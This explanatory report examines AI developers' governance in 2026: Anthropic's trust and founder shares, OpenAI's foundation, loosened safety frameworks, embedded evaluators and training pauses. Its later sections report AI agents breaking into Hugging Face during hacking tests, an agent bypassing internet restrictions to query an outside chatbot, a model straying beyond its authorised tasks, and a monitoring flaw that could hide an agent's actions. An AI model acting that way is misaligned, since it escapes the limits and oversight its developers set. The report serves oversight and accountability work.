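Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the foundation wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, some of its own directors would have to vote to remove themselves. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, as Delaware's attorney general noted after reviewing the restructuring. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what management tells the company's directors without sharing their responsibility for the business.

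The foundation also has a financial interest in speed. Its stake was worth about $220 billion when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2.2 billion. Its directors could argue in good faith that the money would do more good as charitable grants. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

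OpenAI could also try to renegotiate its agreement with the attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify it, if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. This is a guess, but OpenAI does have an incentive to ask, because a foundation that can halt releases makes the shares less attractive to investors who want only profit.

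### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI will not face that pressure in 2026. When it filed a confidential prospectus in June, it said some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. According to Financial Express (2026), he called it an "ill-advised moment" and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could work together. He also said it was unacceptable to take anything like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

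OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In the second quarter, its revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew by almost a third, to $12.3 billion. These results disappointed shareholders, and a listing would have brought closer scrutiny of the company's valuation. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, so it did not urgently need money.

In August, a month before Altman gave his reasons, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date if business went well enough. OpenAI might therefore have waited even without any new worry about safety, so the postponement is weak evidence that the company will give up money to be careful.

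A private company does not have to watch its share price every day, but it also does not have to disclose as much. Aprill says it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires the company to publish little. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its safety committee asks difficult questions every month or hardly ever.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders once worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, anxious investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not. His answer reassured investors, but it is not obviously good news for everyone else, because a board that could not shock investors by dismissing the chief executive could not do so for the sake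 of safety either.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to counter commercial pressure. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. They choose new trustees in consultation with the company. In July 2026, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the newly appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

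The trust no longer stands alone against the shareholders. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, after a series of confidential drafts. The first draft gave the founders no special share, and a later amendment added one with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, had reported in August that the company wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholders. When the shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic had five classes of them, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes:

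| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F | The founders' joint company, Founder LLC | 50.1% on ordinary matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes its own directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

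Amodei and the six other founders each have one vote on how to use the founders' share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The share has no expiry date, but the arrangement winds down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would then keep its right to appoint directors, while ordinary shareholders would elect the rest.

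### Counting the votes on Anthropic's board

The trust elects three of the board's seven directors by itself. The shareholders elect another three, so the founders' majority decides those seats. The trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control this committee, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. Accounts of the trust often give it four seats, including The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but that count includes the seventh seat, which the trust cannot fill alone.

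Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model that the founders want to release. The trustees can replace their three directors with people who will vote for a delay, but they need a fourth vote. If the seventh director favours the release, the trustees cannot replace that director without the founders' committee. The founders can also count on only three seats, but they have an advantage because the managers' decision stands unless a majority of the board votes to overturn it.

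Replacing directors also takes time, and a rival may release a model within weeks. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot give the managers orders or dismiss Amodei itself. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Boston 25 News that removing directors would take effort and that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority.

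The trustees' power looks stronger when the founders agree with them. If large investors demanded faster releases, they could not win a shareholder vote on the founders' three seats and would have no say over the trust's three, so the founders and the trust would together control the whole board. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic's mission much better from outside shareholders than from the founders.

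The founders' special share pays them nothing, but each also has between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares, counting some options and other rights, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $400 million. The pledge reduces their financial incentive to move quickly but doesn't remove it, and a founder who wants to give more to charity still has a reason to want a high share price.

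### Who can overrule or enforce the trust

Anthropic's 2023 design for its Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of stockholders act as a check on the trustees, and the required majority rose over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's designers reasoned that the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful.

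Critics disagree about whether a supermajority of investors should be able to terminate Anthropic's trust. A paper on AI companies' guardians and Ben & Jerry's, which Fortune discussed in June, rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's because of this power. Whether it is a strength depends on whether the main danger is that unaccountable trustees will ruin the company or that investors will want to remove the trustees just when caution becomes expensive.

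The founders' share has added another way to bypass the trustees. After reading the public filing, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. But employees may do little to stop the founders when safety conflicts with the share price. OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board in 2023. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, but most holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days. During that time, a long delay to a model could cost staff a good part of their savings.

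Someone must also be able to sue if Anthropic breaks the trust agreement, for example by refusing to seat a director the trustees elected. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can all sue. Outside shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' special share and the trustees' shares, have held it for a year, and keep it throughout the lawsuit. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) calls this a demanding threshold. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a group would need tens of billions of dollars in shares to qualify.

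This bar matters mainly if the trustees are unwilling to sue because they are passive or too friendly with the managers. Hardly anyone else could then force the company to keep its word, and the public has no right to do so.

### Who approves an Anthropic model

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company tells investors that it decides on releases case by case and may delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on a release.

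Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the company has assessed the risks properly and whether its plans for training or release are acceptable. They do not normally need approval from the board or the trust.

Anthropic might want to release a model that could help hackers, and argue that it adds little danger because a rival already sells something similar. If the decision relies heavily on that kind of argument, the board and the trust must each explicitly approve the Risk Report, the document in which the company sets out the dangers. An extra check is sensible here because every developer in a race can point to the others. This is also the trust's strongest power over a release. The trustees ordinarily have to act to stop a model, but in this case the release cannot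 go ahead until they approve the report.

However, managers can avoid this requirement if they justify the release on other grounds, such as by claiming that the model's safeguards are good enough. Somebody has to judge whether the argument about rivals is the main justification, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals it needs. The requirement also comes from a company policy, which Anthropic has already rewritten to drop its promise to pause on its own, while the trust's right to elect directors is in the company's charter.

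The trustees would need to understand the Risk Report well enough to reject it. Their backgrounds are in global health, national security, law, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees need not be able to run the tests themselves, since they could ask outside experts or refuse to approve a report they found unconvincing. But if Anthropic's staff supply both the evidence and its explanation, the managers will have most of the authority in practice.

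### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if shareholders lose money in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that some decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also says the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

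Such warnings make it harder for investors to complain later that they were not told. They give managers more freedom to be careful but do not commit them to any particular delay.

Anthropic describes competition much more urgently. According to Mowshowitz, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It is willing to accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but wants its other pacing proposals to apply across the industry. A manager could cite the passages about the mission to justify holding back a model, or those about rivals to justify releasing it.

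Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection if they put its mission ahead of profit. Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. In Gadinis's view, Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests. Nobody has tested this protection at a company near Anthropic's size, since the listed companies with the same status, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

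The mission is also much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity, and may not ask the right questions about it. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its own progress towards five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the trust adds a closing commentary. The company plans to publish a report every year. The reports would be a more useful check if the trustees said where they disagreed with the managers.

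Gadinis expects the listing itself to help, because analysts and shareholders will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust. Investors can learn more about Anthropic than about OpenAI. But they will ask mainly about dangers that could lower the share price, which are only some of the dangers to the public.

### Founder control at other developers

Seven founders who must agree are a stronger check than a single founder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg and Pau. Musk's AI company xAI now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, and SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power in his hands. Neither company has a body like Anthropic's trust, which elects part of the board. If Zuckerberg or Musk wants to release a model, other shareholders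 cannot outvote him.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that supporters of founder control say it lets leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price, while many index funds and governance advocates oppose it. The supporters' argument applies well to AI safety if shareholders always want fast deployment and founders want caution.

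Meta's history shows that a founder with enough control to ignore shareholders who want more profit can also ignore shareholders who are worried about safety. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has final authority over it. When Google went public in 2004, it included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics say Google later abandoned it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's agreement with California are better protection than a motto because each gives particular people a power they can use.

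### Whether anyone has said no

OpenAI's directors defied management in 2023 and lost. Since then, neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a release that managers wanted. Both companies held back models or paused work in 2026, but as far as the public knows, their managers made those decisions.

Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing decisions that lost it money or influence. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, that these include delaying the Mythos model, filtering very strictly against biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, whose own list includes about $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker safety policy. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions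 on Amodei's list were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. These decisions are good evidence that the managers care about safety, but they are little evidence of what would happen if the managers stopped caring, which is the situation the trust exists for.

Defenders of the trust can fairly argue that Amodei may drop risky plans because he expects the trustees to object. Frazier calls Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen. He also calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees.

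On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. It can replace the whole board, and its committee can halt any release for safety reasons. But several of its directors also help run the business they oversee, and the foundation grows richer when the business does. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. A trustee worried about a particular model would probably find it easier to vote against it than one of those OpenAI directors would, but in most cases Anthropic wouldn't need the trustee's vote.

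Sharma suggests ways to test whether such rights work. Before approving a launch, a board should ask the chief financial officer how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and employees' pay. The company should also write down who can impose a pause and what must change before work resumes. If someone overrides a pause, the company should record who did so and why before releasing the model. Neither company would have to publish this record immediately, but directors, trustees or an attorney general could later compare it with what happened and see whether managers had gone ahead despite a safety objection.

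## Whether developers kept their safety commitments

A director who wants to stop a release is in a stronger position if the company has already said publicly what it would consider too dangerous. Most frontier developers have done this in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Developers began writing these policies in 2023, before they faced the most expensive decisions, and several have since loosened theirs.

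### How a safety framework works

For hacking, for example, the developer first sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It then chooses tests, such as attacks on practice networks, that should show when a model is getting close. Under the framework, a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, such as software that blocks requests for help with attacks and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer may have to hold the model back or stop training it. The chief executive usually decides whether the tests and safeguards are good enough.

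A developer can loosen any of these parts without changing the others. A strict promise to pause has little effect if the threshold is so high, or the test so easy to pass, that nothing ever triggers a pause.

The developer can also rewrite the promise. Suppose that keeping it would cost $500 million in delayed sales, and that openly breaking it would cost $800 million because customers and staff would stop trusting the company. The developer will keep the promise if those are its only options, but if it can change the text six months earlier, when no particular model is at stake, and lose only $100 million in goodwill, it will do that instead. A law is harder to rewrite because the developer needs the consent of people who don't profit from the release. A promise the developer can rewrite still has some value, since employees and journalists can compare the old text with the new one and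 ask why it changed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or releasing more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

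Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead. If three developers release similar models within weeks of each other, probably none of them has one. The new promise therefore applies mainly when a delay would set Anthropic back least. The company has not promised to stop in a close race, where the economic models predict the strongest temptation to neglect safety.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. The company also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single developer might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help. It replaced the old promise with commitments to publish regular Risk Reports and a plan for improving its safeguards,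 and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set up a scorecard of dangers and a Safety Advisory Group. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

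These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly copying a careless rival, but one careless release can lower the standard for everyone. If each developer may relax its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, each relaxation adds little danger by itself, but the least careful developer largely decides how much protection the public gets.

### What the audits measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean poor security or good security that the company didn't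 disclose.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one, so at least eight of the twenty have not. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. The grades cover only the text of the frameworks, so they don't show whether companies follow them.

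The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. The overall score is the average of the experts' assessments, and a 4.0 corresponds to an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
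|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. The experts found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

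The index is more useful for such findings than for its exact scores. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A careful company can still lose marks for not endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, or for not answering the institute's survey.

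### Failing to publish and failing to act

Publishing safety test results late breaks a different promise from skipping the tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release. If so, the delay did not make the model more dangerous, but it prevented outsiders from checking Google's judgement in time to object to the launch.

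In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "high" hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required to keep a model from acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

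The group looks for violations, so its examples cannot show how often companies keep their commitments. But the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows a weakness that an audit of documents would miss. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what its unclear wording meant, and stood to gain from the looser interpretation. An independent referee might also have ruled for OpenAI, but that ruling would have been more convincing.

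### Computing power, staff and time

Keeping safety promises also depends on what companies spend. Anthropic said that about 6% of its AI research computing power went to safety work in a sample week. That figure depends on what the company counts as safety work, since some of that work also makes a model easier to sell. Computing power is also a poor measure of work that people do mainly by reading and interviewing. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no spending figure.

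OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that share and OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI did not keep its promise. The 20% and Anthropic's 6% are shares of different totals, so they can't be used to compare how much the two companies spent.

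The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is plausible for tests that staff can repeat unchanged, but less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because people need time to explore a model before they know what to automate.

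In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to examine whether competition deprives responsible-AI teams of influence, using company documents, press reports and academic work. All four had visible ethics structures, but he found that these were mostly advisory and had little power to change important decisions when the company was in a hurry. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the teams lacked real authority, and many had little formal authority either.

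The study usefully describes how such teams lose influence, but it can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies, and he included no companies without these features for comparison. He classified all the documents alone, without interviews or internal records. He found little visible conflict at Microsoft, yet he took the company as a sign that good structures do not remove the danger. One of his main examples, Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, happened in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present race.

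Developers can also move resources towards safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had moved to alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November 2026, and that more than 100 others were due to follow. Salaries make this expensive, and outsiders can later check whether the staff stayed in those roles.

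### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI, and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

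In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

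A week later, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the company sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the first tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological dangers, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, with similar publishing rights and the widest access.

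OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A defined project for each organisation |
| Duration | Part of a pledge of permanent access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
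| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly challenge narrow redactions | Publication after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally protected material or model architecture | No access to internal staff chat, according to one researcher |

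Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and CNA give the details of Anthropic's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of the projects at OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits on contact. In it, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

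Depending on the project, OpenAI's assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and it has kept the right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see. But an assessor who can ask only the questions in a project plan is likely to miss problems that nobody expected. An engineer who knows of such a problem could tell the assessor only if she were on the approved list or let OpenAI know that she wanted to talk.

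OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar conclusion while praising the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. So far, Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has carried out a weaker version of what it promised.

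Funding is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. But Faculty could depend on the contract much more than Accenture does, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

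METR is less exposed to this pressure because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August funding update. But it still needs each developer's permission to get access. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. The auditors in Gujarat became more honest when factories could no longer choose and pay them, but AI developers still choose their evaluators.

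### Retreat or correction

Developers may have changed their frameworks to retreat from commitments under competition, or to correct rules that had proved unworkable. Some of Anthropic's reasons support the second explanation. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and a threshold is a poor trigger for a pause if testers cannot tell when a model has reached it. A company that keeps such a rule may end up arguing about its wording, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. More detailed Risk Reports, checked by outsiders, could do more for safety than a dramatic promise that nobody knows how to apply.

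That explanation does not account for the new condition about rivals. If unclear tests were the whole problem, Anthropic could have clarified them and kept its promise to pause. Kaplan's argument that stopping alone would help nobody is also too strong if Gan's model is even roughly right. In that model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk, though much less than a common rule would. The model does leave out the influence a leading company has over others, which matters to Anthropic.

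Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise of embedded evaluators fits his account, although its terms turned out weaker. But looser rules can also spread. In April 2025, OpenAI made its requirements depend on what rivals did, and ten months later Anthropic did the same with its promise to pause. The order doesn't prove that OpenAI's change caused Anthropic's.

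Amodei's proposals are the best evidence that Anthropic dropped its promise more because of competition than because of any fault in the original idea. In November 2026 he called for a law that could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This is close to the rule Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

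## The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident the others would follow. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all stopped or postponed some of their work. Most of these pauses lasted days or weeks, and as far as the public knows, the companies made all but one of the decisions themselves.

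### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller runs went ahead under new controls, but the largest planned run had to wait for more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

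On 7 August, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" hacking ability. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards for such a model, so the company slowed Astra's development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had critical hacking ability but that its safeguards were good enough. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced hacking functions restricted to a small group. The framework caused the delay, but OpenAI itself judged when the delay could end.

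A wider pause followed within weeks. An agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. News reports differ on when and why the company then paused its work, and the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI's own report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dates the incident to 20 September and gives it as the reason for the pause, which should resolve the disagreement.

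The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Whether or not this alert was that serious, confusion delayed the stop by two hours even though the company was willing to stop.

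OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. It had announced this wider pause by 25 September and ended it on 1 October, so the pause lasted between six and eleven days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found and fixed further flaws during the pause and did not announce the restart until 23 October.

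Outsiders therefore could not question the restart beforehand, though they had some reason to. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses in its internal safeguards, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published a summary on 22 October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to remove sensitive information from the public version.

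Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than a pause in research, since OpenAI was only weeks from earning money from the model. But GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month before, so customers lost an improvement rather than a product they relied on.

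Meta's case is harder to judge. In mid-September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned it while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay may well have been real, but he had an interest in presenting it as proof that companies can be trusted to act alone.

### Anthropic's delays

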